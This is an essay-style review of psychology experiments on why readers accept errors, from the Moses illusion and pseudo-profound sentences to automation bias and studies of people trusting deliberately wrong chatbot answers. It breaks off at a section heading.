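Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested two possible explanations for why people let such errors pass: they notice the errors but politely ignore them, or they don't care enough to look. The researchers gave people 40 questions, half of them with a wrong name or detail, warned them that some questions had no answer, and offered that as an option every time. In an experiment with 200 people, participants answered more than half of the faulty questions as though they were sound. The figure was still 52% when the researchers counted only questions about facts that the participants were shown to know.

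Paying for correct answers made little difference in two further experiments. Speckmann and Unkelbach offered some of their 613 students up to €12, with deductions for wrong answers. These students fell for 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions on average, compared with 8.9 among students who earned nothing extra. They also chose "don't know" more often, but did not give more correct answers overall.

Readers can miss an error even when their attention is drawn to it. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996), people missed 25% of the errors when the critical word was printed in capitals, compared with 34% when nothing was in capitals. In another experiment, some participants were told to look only for faults and not to answer the questions. They missed 38% of the errors, about the same as the people who also had to answer (37%), but they rejected 11% of the sound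 questions, compared with 5%. Looking only for faults had made them more suspicious, but no better at telling faulty questions from sound ones.

First asking people about what set the wrong person apart, such as which sea Moses parted, did help. Kamas and colleagues found that people then missed 30% of the errors instead of about 42%, and did not reject sound questions more often. A general warning to be careful with chatbots may therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance. Thinking about what a particular word in the answer means seems more useful.

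These experiments support Constantin's claim that readers accept text that roughly fits. They also suggest that her title overestimates people who are concentrating, since participants missed a large share of the errors even though they expected them and some had money at stake. The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, because each question contained a single wrong word chosen to be hard to spot, while GPT-2 made the more obvious error of giving its unicorns one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

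Accepting a rough fit is usually right. Someone who asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark almost certainly means Noah, and wants the answer "two". Kamas and colleagues argue that memory has to work this way, since faces and voices are never quite the same twice. They mention a man whose memory was so exact that he had trouble recognising people.

The habit can also make a reader supply sense that isn't there. Bohan describes an experiment by Wason and Reich in which people paraphrased the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Many of them took it to mean that doctors should treat every head injury. Taken literally, it means that people should ignore every head injury, just as "no missile is too small to be banned" means that governments should ban every missile. The readers knew what a sensible author would have meant and read the sentence that way, and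 they would do the same with text written by a machine.

### Finding depth in random sentences

A reader who misses "Moses" has still understood a question, whereas *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) tested sentences that have no meaning to understand. The sentences came from websites that randomly combine vague buzzwords into statements such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". In the first of four studies, 279 students rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. More than a quarter of the students gave an average above 3, and only 18% gave one below 2.

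Inattention probably doesn't explain these ratings. The instructions asked the students to think about what each sentence might mean. About 35% of them failed a check on whether they were reading instructions, but the results were similar without them. The ratings fit better with a default to humility, where readers who don't understand a sentence assume the fault is theirs. Pennycook and colleagues quote Sperber's remark that readers often think what they have failed to grasp is profound, and they expected more reflective people to be readier to blame the sentence than themselves.

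Students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test gave the random sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33). That test consists of short mathematical problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, so its questions are much like Hanson's. But people who rate everything low would also rate nonsense low, so the researchers added real motivational quotations for comparison, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". In the fourth study, people gave the quotations 3.13 on average and the random sentences 2.29, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. It is uncertain whether reflective people are better at this. People's scores on a similar set of reasoning problems correlated with the gap between their ratings of the two kinds of sentence at 0.23 in the third study and 0.10 in the fourth, where the correlation could have been due to chance.

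The participants also had some reason to be charitable. Nobody told them that software had written the sentences, and Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume statements in a psychology study mean something. Rating a sentence "somewhat profound" is also much weaker than believing it. Still, the tendency to find such sentences profound doesn't seem to be limited to Western readers, since *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* (2022) found no difference between Japanese and Western participants in how receptive they were to them.

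People judge a statement more charitably when it carries a respected name. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes an international experiment in which people rated seemingly profound statements higher when the researchers attributed them to a scientist than to a spiritual guru. The effect was strongest among atheists. Attributing a meaningless statement to a scientist doesn't give it meaning, though it is sensible to trust scientists' claims about their own fields.

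### What remains now that the machines make sense

Current models no longer make GPT-2's gross contradictions, such as losing count of a unicorn's horns. They also solve problems far harder than the one Constantin set her applicants, although she thought in 2019 that explicit reasoning was generally beyond machine learning. Someone who reads a current chatbot's answer closely for absurdities will usually find none, whether the answer is right or wrong. Detection tests measure how well people recognise machine-made text by other signs.

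Constantin could use GPT-2 to test her own attention, because if a sample seemed fine, she had been skimming. Good prose from a current model doesn't reveal skimming in this way, so readers have to test themselves. They can stop after a paragraph, look away and put its claim in their own words, then say what would have to be different for the claim to be false. The reader of the paragraph about albumin would get no further than "it's transient". Someone who has just read about rent ceilings might manage "they cause shortages" but be unable to say when a ceiling would not. The check measures the reader's grasp of the text, so it works equally well on GPT-2, a current model and a professor. It takes perhaps half a minute, which is too long for every paragraph but not for one that the reader is about to act on.

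Being able to restate a claim does not show whether it is true. "You can safely take ibuprofen with warfarin" is clear but false, and a reader who can restate it accurately is in just as much danger as one who cannot, though the first reader at least knows which claim to verify.

Treating a passage as unread may also be harder than it sounds, because some of its words may stay with a reader who didn't follow it and declines to act on it. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which people saw either a faulty question or a sound version of it, and researchers later asked them for the right name (who took the animals on the ark?). People who had seen the faulty question gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for those who had seen the sound version. Constantin wondered whether practice would make people better at defaulting to null, but did not test it.

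### Sound material that is too hard

A beginner who applied "default to null" to everything difficult would throw away a lot of good material. A medical student follows little of their first pharmacology lecture, though most of it is true. One commenter on Constantin's essay felt sure that Flannery O'Connor's story "A Good Man Is Hard to Find" meant something, but had no idea what. Either of them would be wrong to conclude that the material had no meaning.

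Constantin could reply that default to null governs what a reader believes and doesn't stop them from rereading the passage. People who have never opened a textbook can still decide to study it. The student can mark the hard pages and return to them when they know more, but shouldn't leave the lecture thinking they have learned them. The rule also doesn't have to cover a conclusion the reader understands. If a leaflet follows three baffling sentences about albumin with "do not take ibuprofen", a patient can rely on that instruction because the leaflet comes from a trustworthy source. Hardwig's defence of relying on experts applies to this case.

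The reply is weaker when the reader can't follow the warning itself. Suppose the leaflet says only that "concomitant NSAID use potentiates haemorrhagic risk". A patient who was about to take ibuprofen, and who treats the sentence as if they hadn't read it, will take it. But unlike someone who never opened the leaflet, they know it contains a sentence about their medicine that they can't interpret. A bleed would be so much worse than the trouble of asking a pharmacist that they should ask, even if such sentences are rarely warnings that apply to them.

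## Experiments in which people receive wrong AI answers

A clear but wrong answer gives readers no sign that they may need help, whereas a passage they can't follow does. In ordinary life, nobody may ever learn how many people accepted the wrong answer. Researchers therefore plant wrong answers and count how many people adopt them. They were already doing this with flight computers in the 1990s.

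### Automation bias in the cockpit

An automated aid can lead its user into two kinds of error. For example, pilots make an error of omission when they miss a fault because the computer raised no alarm, and an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the computer even though their instruments contradict it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments did better. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared the same events with and without an aid. The aid made people miss problems,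 but they did modestly better on the events where it worked properly, so the value of such an aid depends on how often it fails.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tested professional pilots and found that telling some of them they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but a careful temperament could explain both the feeling and the behaviour. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so people's later reports of how carefully they checked may be unreliable.

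*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. This applies less well to a chatbot user, who is usually looking straight at the wrong answer, than to a pilot who is flying, talking on the radio and watching for alarms.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

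Other researchers found that people trusted machines too little. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation".

The two results are compatible if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it err. The wording of the experiment also matters. *Overtrust in Algorithms* (Schreck, Klingbeil and Grüzner, 2023) cites work in which researchers got opposite results by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm.

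In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do or don't find out about an AI's errors. Students answered 30 two-option questions on science, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it argued against each student's own answer to a question they had been unsure about.

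When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had always been right adopted its final answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had always been wrong. Even 61% is well above the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues expected to switch by chance, given how unsure the students were. In a second experiment, where students were not told the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. Students followed the adviser readily from the start, and their reliance fell only when they had evidence against it. It seems that people become averse to an adviser only when someone reveals its errors, which rarely happens while they are using a chatbot.

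In a later experiment with feedback, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The difference can't be attributed to algorithm appreciation alone, because the chatbots and humans wrote their own arguments and the chatbots may have argued better.

### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave studied the question with the kind of chatbot that people use every day. Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants had a chat window running GPT-4o beside the puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

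Gizmodo's *Cognitive Surrender Is a New and Useful Term* gives a classic puzzle of this type, though Shaw and Nave used adapted versions. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? A chatbot instructed to answer incorrectly would say "100 minutes", and might explain that the machines, widgets and minutes all increase together. The correct answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time. In 100 minutes, 100 machines would make 2,000 widgets. Anyone who does this arithmetic can catch the error without consulting another source.

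In Study 1, 359 people did the puzzles in a university laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. Those without it got 45.8% right, while those with it got 71.0% right when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. The people with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

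Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from it.

The chatbot helped more than it hurt, even though it was wrong about half of the time. People's accuracy with it averaged 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%), five points higher than without it. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was wrong on 5% of the puzzles, they would have got about 69% right. The chatbot would have lowered their accuracy only if it had been wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles or more.

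People also got puzzles wrong because they used the chatbot too little. On puzzles where it would have given the right answer, people still gave 29 wrong answers in every 100. About 25 of those 29 came from people who never opened the chat, and about four came from people who read the right answer and rejected it.

### A time limit, then pay and feedback

In Study 2, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

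A time limit didn't clearly make people more willing to follow wrong AI answers. They followed 72.3% of them with the limit and 74.6% without it. But across the three studies, the share of wrong answers that people corrected fell by about 12 percentage points under time pressure, to 6.2%. Some of this drop may be due to people running out of time, since a missing answer counted as an error.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%).

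| Study 3 | Correct without the chatbot | Correct when it was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback did not reduce the harm from wrong answers, however. People who received both scored 19 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, compared with a 12-point difference in the control group. Pay and feedback improved people's own reasoning at least as much as their ability to reject the chatbot's wrong answers, so a wrong answer could displace more good reasoning.

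### Trust, enjoyment of thinking and intelligence

After the puzzles, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

Trust had the most consistent link with following wrong answers. In Study 1, once people had opened the chat, those one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds, although intelligence didn't predict following in Study 2. People who enjoyed thinking opened the chat less often in Study 1. After opening it, they were no better than others at rejecting wrong answers in that study, but they were better in the pooled data.

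These are all correlations. The one with trust is also hard to interpret because the questionnaire came last. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake would probably report less trust in it, so low trust could be a result of catching the error instead of a cause.

### Was it reasonable to follow the chatbot?

Shaw and Nave call these results cognitive surrender, but much of the participants' behaviour would have been sensible given what they knew. ChatGPT usually gets familiar puzzles right, and nobody told them that this version had been tampered with. In the first two studies they also earned nothing extra for being right. As with the traveller's visa, checking an answer is worth the effort only if a wrong one has consequences.

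Study 3 partly answers this objection, because it gave people a reason to check the chatbot's answers and a chance to discover its errors. If they had merely learned to distrust it, they would have rejected more of its right answers too, but they rejected fewer, so they must have been judging individual answers. This suggests that people in the control group could have caught more errors if they had tried, as one would expect if they had surrendered.

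But people still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers. Perhaps they hadn't had time to learn. Each person had six puzzles with a chatbot, which gave wrong answers to half of them, so someone who opened the chat half of the time would have seen only one or two wrong answers. The study also can't separate the effects of pay and feedback, because the same people got both.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment exactly. The closest later work is *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested the effect of paying people without giving them feedback. They asked 3,132 people about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. The AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one of the five experiments, people without the advice declined 44% of the questions,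 while people who could ask for it declined 3%. Across the unpaid groups, access to the advice cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

Participants who earned $0.10 for a right answer and lost $0.10 for a wrong one asked for advice less often and answered more questions correctly, but the improvement was modest. In the fourth of the five experiments, for example, correct answers rose from 11% to 16% among people with access to AI, still far below the 27% among paid participants without it.

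The experiment shows that people easily become less willing to admit ignorance, but not that they were foolish to follow the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following it could not have been sensible delegation because it was so unreliable, but the participants hadn't seen its record. Under the experiment's payment scheme, answering was the better choice for anyone who thought the advice was more likely right than wrong, and most people would think that of a chatbot.

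### Who opened the chat, and what they would have answered alone

Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to open the chat. This doesn't undermine the difference between their accuracy with right answers and with wrong ones, because the chatbot's answers were right or wrong at random. But the 79.8% figure covers only people who asked for help, and they may have been the most trusting or the most stuck. Study 3 doesn't resolve this, because its chat was also optional.

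The figures from Study 1 suggest that the people who asked the chatbot were not unusually weak at the puzzles. They imply that people who didn't open the chat got between 44% and 50% right, about the same as the group with no chatbot. In their last experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the advice automatically. Without pay, the share of questions that people declined still fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

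A more serious problem is that the chatbot's wrong answer was the mistake people were already inclined to make. Someone who would have said "100 minutes" anyway, and then read it in the chat, is counted as having followed a wrong answer. Without the chatbot, people answered wrongly more than half the time. If those who opened the chat would have done equally badly alone, the wrong answer changed the outcome for at least 26 in every 100 of them, which is far fewer than 80. Study 3 used the same kind of puzzle, so it has the same problem.

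The puzzles are also well known. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes the classic ones as saturated and calls for new ones. A participant who remembers the widget puzzle can reject a wrong answer without thinking, so familiarity would make people look more vigilant than they are.

In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues avoided the problem of shared mistakes by recording the answers of 420 students before the students received advice. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly. The students' average confidence in these correct answers had been 95%.

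| Earlier advice | Persuaded, if they had learned the correct answers | Persuaded, if they had not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The researchers assigned students to these groups at random, so this is the best evidence that feedback makes the difference. Feedback protected students from an adviser with a bad record, but it also made them more likely to give up a correct answer when the adviser had a good record. People who use accurate chatbots will sometimes make the same mistake, even though their trust is justified. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could have been due to chance.

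In the first experiment, a typical conversation ran to about six messages, so people engaged with the argument before they changed their minds. Students in the third experiment were fairly good at resisting the adviser when it gave only its answer, without a conversation. It persuaded 17% of them that way, compared with 42% when it could argue.

### What the experiments leave unobserved

All three of Shaw and Nave's studies used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Its reasoning ability hardly matters, because the researchers decided which answers it gave. The error rate matters more, because current chatbots would rarely get these puzzles wrong, and the studies of rare targets suggest that people may become worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually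 right.

The studies also recorded people's answers but not their thoughts. When the chatbot was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2% across the studies) and successfully correcting it as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. Someone who thought hard and still made the usual mistake would count as having surrendered, so the figures measure overreliance. Lack of scrutiny probably explains much of this overreliance, and the results of Study 3 support that, but the studies did not observe it directly.

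The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described no longer evaluating what the AI produced, and one was ashamed of relying on it instead of their own knowledge. Such accounts are more direct evidence of the experience of surrender than a puzzle score is, but they can't establish what caused it or how common it is.

In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) object to Shaw and Nave's theory, which treats AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. They accept that the theory captures something important but prefer their own account, "System 0". Shaw and Nave's accuracy figures would be the same under either theory.

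### Advice that conflicts with one's own evidence

People solving a puzzle have only their own reasoning to rely on. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, studied people who also had evidence that the advice might be bad. Schreck and colleagues had earlier described a version of the experiment, which is a game between two players. The first player either keeps a sum of money or hands it all to the second, in which case it triples. The second player then either keeps everything or returns half.

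Suppose the sum is $10. If the first player hands it over, it becomes $30, and the second player returns either $15 or nothing. Handing it over is a good bet only if the second player returns the $15 more than two-thirds of the time. If the second player has done so in one round out of five, the first player can expect to get back $3 on average and should keep the $10. An adviser then recommends handing it over. The researchers told some players that the advice came from an expert and others that it came from an AI.

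Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing advice came from an AI led people to follow it too readily, even when it contradicted the available evidence and their own assessment. This often left them and others worse off. "Too readily" here means against the player's better judgement. This is a less clear-cut mistake than accepting a wrong answer to a puzzle, because a partner's next move is never certain and advice that looks wrong may turn out well.

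When people know nothing about a particular AI system, they seem to rely on high expectations of AI in general. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to spot the lies. With a poor AI adviser, they did worse than they did unaided if they didn't know how poor it was, but their performance recovered once the researchers revealed its quality. A good adviser helped whether or not people knew it was good.

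### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

Customers have some reason to assume that somebody has checked what a chatbot on an airline's or hospital's website says, but nobody has yet established whether an organisation's name on a chatbot makes people less careful. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, looked for evidence of this and found very little, so they relied mostly on studies of ordinary chatbots and search tools.

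They distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and acting on it. All 18 studies in their table measured whether people acted on the answer, but only six looked at checking and two at scepticism. Most of the field therefore shares Shaw and Nave's difficulty in observing scrutiny.

An organisation's easiest precaution is a notice that its chatbot can make mistakes. In a randomised trial cited by Blanchard and colleagues, such a notice did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, which fits the lie-detection result. Explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In another experiment, they made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

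A notice may not protect the organisation either. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Conditions under which scrutiny drops

Most of these experiments recorded whether people followed bad advice, so researchers usually had to infer that people scrutinised the advice less. "Random assignment" means that researchers decided by chance who faced a condition, so they can say that the condition caused the difference in behaviour. "Correlation" means that the condition and the behaviour tended to occur together.

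| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An automated aid is watching for problems | Random assignment | People miss problems they would otherwise catch (Skitka and colleagues) |
| Several tasks compete for attention | Review of experiments with varied designs | People monitor the automation less closely (Parasuraman and Manzey) |
| An AI answer is available | Random assignment | People rarely say "I don't know" (Marcoccia and colleagues) |
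| Nobody reveals the correct answers | Random assignment | An adviser's bad record no longer puts people off (Jones and colleagues) |
| The AI argues its case | Random assignment | More people give up a correct answer (Jones and colleagues) |
| Accuracy earns nothing | Random assignment | People ask for bad advice more often and get fewer answers right (Marcoccia and colleagues) |
| Accuracy earns nothing and there is no feedback | Random assignment, both together | People reject half as many wrong answers (Shaw and Nave) |
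| Time is short | Random assignment | People correct fewer wrong answers, but don't clearly follow more of them (Shaw and Nave) |
| People know the advice comes from an AI | Random assignment | They follow it against their own assessment (Klingbeil and colleagues) |
| The person trusts AI | Correlation | They follow more wrong answers (Shaw and Nave) |
| The person dislikes effortful thinking or has lower fluid intelligence | Correlation, not in every study | They follow more wrong answers (Shaw and Nave) |
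| The person is unsure of their own answer | Correlation | The adviser persuades them more often (Jones and colleagues) |
| The AI flatters the person | Correlation | The adviser persuades them more often (Jones and colleagues) |
| The person doesn't feel accountable | Correlation; assigning accountability had no significant effect | Pilots double-check less (Mosier and colleagues) |

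## Experiments in which people are free to check

In most of the experiments above, people had only their own knowledge to check the machine's answer against. At home, a chatbot user can open another tab to check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave people that freedom in *The Decision to Verify* and recorded how they used it.

The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running GPT-4.1, including links to its sources. The researchers randomly selected three questions to have right answers and three to have wrong ones. A button opened Google's results for the question, and people could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension, which participants had agreed to install, recorded the address of each page they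 visited.

Most people treated all six questions the same way. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted sources other than AI, such as search results and ordinary web pages, on every question, and 63 did so on none. The other 54 consulted them on some questions but not others. People were no more likely to look when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. The figures in the researchers' statistical model imply that about 90% of the variation they couldn't explain came from differences between people, and none from differences between questions.

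Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people looked things up. When trust was one standard deviation higher, the odds that someone consulted a non-AI source on a given question were about 93% lower. More trusting people were more likely to message the experiment's chatbot, which is a poor way to test that chatbot's answer.

Yazan and colleagues treat this as trust that people had before the experiment, but they asked about it after the six questions. As with Shaw and Nave's questionnaire, low trust may therefore partly result from catching the chatbot's mistakes.

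### A habit or a sensible policy

Checking in this experiment looks more like a personal habit than a response to something suspicious in the answer. People who checked must have come across wrong answers, yet participants did not consult non-AI sources more often as the questions went on. Their own accounts were also misleading: 115 people said afterwards that they checked only under certain conditions, but only 54 looked up some questions and not others, though some of the 115 may have varied their use of AI sources instead.

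But a person who followed the checking formula would also have checked all six answers or none. The questions were similarly obscure and carried the same small reward, and people rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7, so they had little reason to suspect one answer more than another. Everyday questions differ much more. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 regular users of AI in the United States. Only 14 said they always verified its answers, and 39 said they never did. Someone who doesn't check answers about elephants and dolphins may still check one about a drug dose. To test this, an experiment would have to give the same person questions with very different stakes.

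Participants had no financial reason to check. The reward for accuracy was £0.10 per question, and the study paid £12.50 an hour, or about £0.21 a minute. A one-minute check could therefore earn at most £0.10, less than a minute of the participant's time was worth at that rate. The 82 people who checked every question must have had another motive, such as curiosity or a wish to do the job properly.

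Taking part probably also encouraged people to check, because they had installed an extension that tracked their browsing and had a search button in front of them. Most people who opened the survey left when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative. But people would presumably check more if a wrong answer had consequences for them. The 41% who looked up everything is therefore not an estimate of how many people do so at home, where far fewer than half of a chatbot's answers are wrong.

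### Why a search may not help

People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer. The way Yazan and colleagues chose their questions explains at least some of this result, which seems to undermine the most common advice about chatbots.

The researchers had planned to use questions that AI systems had answered badly in a public comparison, but found that current models got most of them right. They kept one and wrote five more on which online sources conflict. For the chatbot's wrong answer, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results. In the question about mirrors, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, from a 2006 study. The elephants became more famous, and several websites say they were first. A person who searched could easily find a page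 that gave the same wrong answer as the chatbot.

The question that participants got wrong most often asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009, in France, as the right answer, but they acknowledge that 2000, in Estonia, is correct on a slightly different reading of the question. A careful search could therefore have led people away from the answer that the researchers counted as right.

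Searching the web should expose some chatbot errors more reliably than others. If a chatbot invents a court case, a search will find no trace of it, but if it repeats a mistake from a popular website, a search may lead to that website. Chatbots that search the web before answering probably invent fewer things, so their remaining errors may be harder for users to catch by searching.

People also didn't need much confirmation. When they explained how they chose their answers, they most often mentioned agreement between sources, and they had always seen the chatbot's answer first. Yazan and colleagues think many accepted a single page that agreed with the chatbot as enough confirmation. One such page would be weak evidence, because when sources conflict, people can nearly always find one that agrees.

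Searching online can also mislead people about news. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024, cited by Yazan and colleagues) describes five experiments on false news. Searching made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with poor digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable results. A plausible reason for the effect is that searching for a false story's wording tends to bring up other pages that repeat it. The experiments used stories that had already been published, so the result applies more to errors that chatbots copy from the web than to errors they make up.

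### A second AI and a friendly tone

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting another AI instead, because people who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI-written search summaries, were more accurate. Their data don't strongly support this advice. A given person did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual, so the people who generally used more may simply have been better at such questions. Extra AI sources also made no significant difference when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most. Most of the apparent benefit came from questions where the chatbot was already right and another AI could confirm it.

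People who were familiar with more terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" didn't check more often, but they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found when they checked.

Half of the participants received a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. With this version, the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high. The effect was nearly as large for right answers but just missed statistical significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was significant only for wrong answers, but warmth probably makes people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. That would do more good than harm if the chatbot is usually right, though it wouldn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's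 tone when they explained their decisions, and four of them disliked it.

People also made mistakes by trusting the chatbot too little. When they thought a question was too difficult for it, they were more likely to reject its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Over all six questions, this hurt them slightly more than it helped, even though the chatbot was wrong half of the time. However, people rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already found a source that contradicted the chatbot.

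### Links that few people open

Only 1% of the non-AI pages that Yazan and colleagues' participants visited came from the chatbot's own links, which should have been the easiest way to check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, also found little use of references when they asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. Students' hover and click rates for references were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

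Most of the students' satisfaction ratings were above 4 out of 5, even for systems whose references were often poor. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems reliably, and the systems date from July 2025. Students might also have already understood some of the topics, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, in which case not clicking the references was reasonable. But they had been told to evaluate accuracy, so they probably used references more than people who only want an answer.

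### Passages, explanations and whole documents

A reader who opens a link often has to search a long page. A system could instead show the relevant passages, or have an AI explain whether the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with giving people the whole document.

In one experiment, 162 participants judged 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as whether researchers had used motion-activated cameras or drones with thermal imaging. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. The participants were split into three groups of 54. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

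| What people could check with | Time per correct judgement | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. The explanations saved the most time, but people who read them accepted more than half of the wrong answers and were just as confident in their judgements as the other groups. The differences were largest for answers that summarised or listed several things, while all three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers such as a location.

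The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it received (it sometimes objected anyway). A current model that was free to disagree would probably catch many of these errors, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect of one-sided explanations than of AI explanations in general.

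The high rate of wrong answers also affects which option looks best. If only 5% of the answers were wrong, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, people with the full article would make about ten mistakes per 100 answers, nearly nine of them rejections of right answers. Those with passages would make about 16, and those with explanations would make about five, as would someone who accepted every answer without reading.

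In that case, full articles and passages would be worth the trouble only if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one. People with the full article would accept about one wrong answer per 100, compared with three for those with explanations and five for those who didn't check. In practice, people who expected fewer errors would probably reject fewer right answers, but might also miss more wrong ones.

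The researchers excluded responses from people who had barely opened the material, so this experiment measures how well people check once they look, not how often they choose to check.

Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found much the same trade-off when 80 people checked factual claims. People who read a language model's explanations worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong.

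### Explanations in which the error is visible

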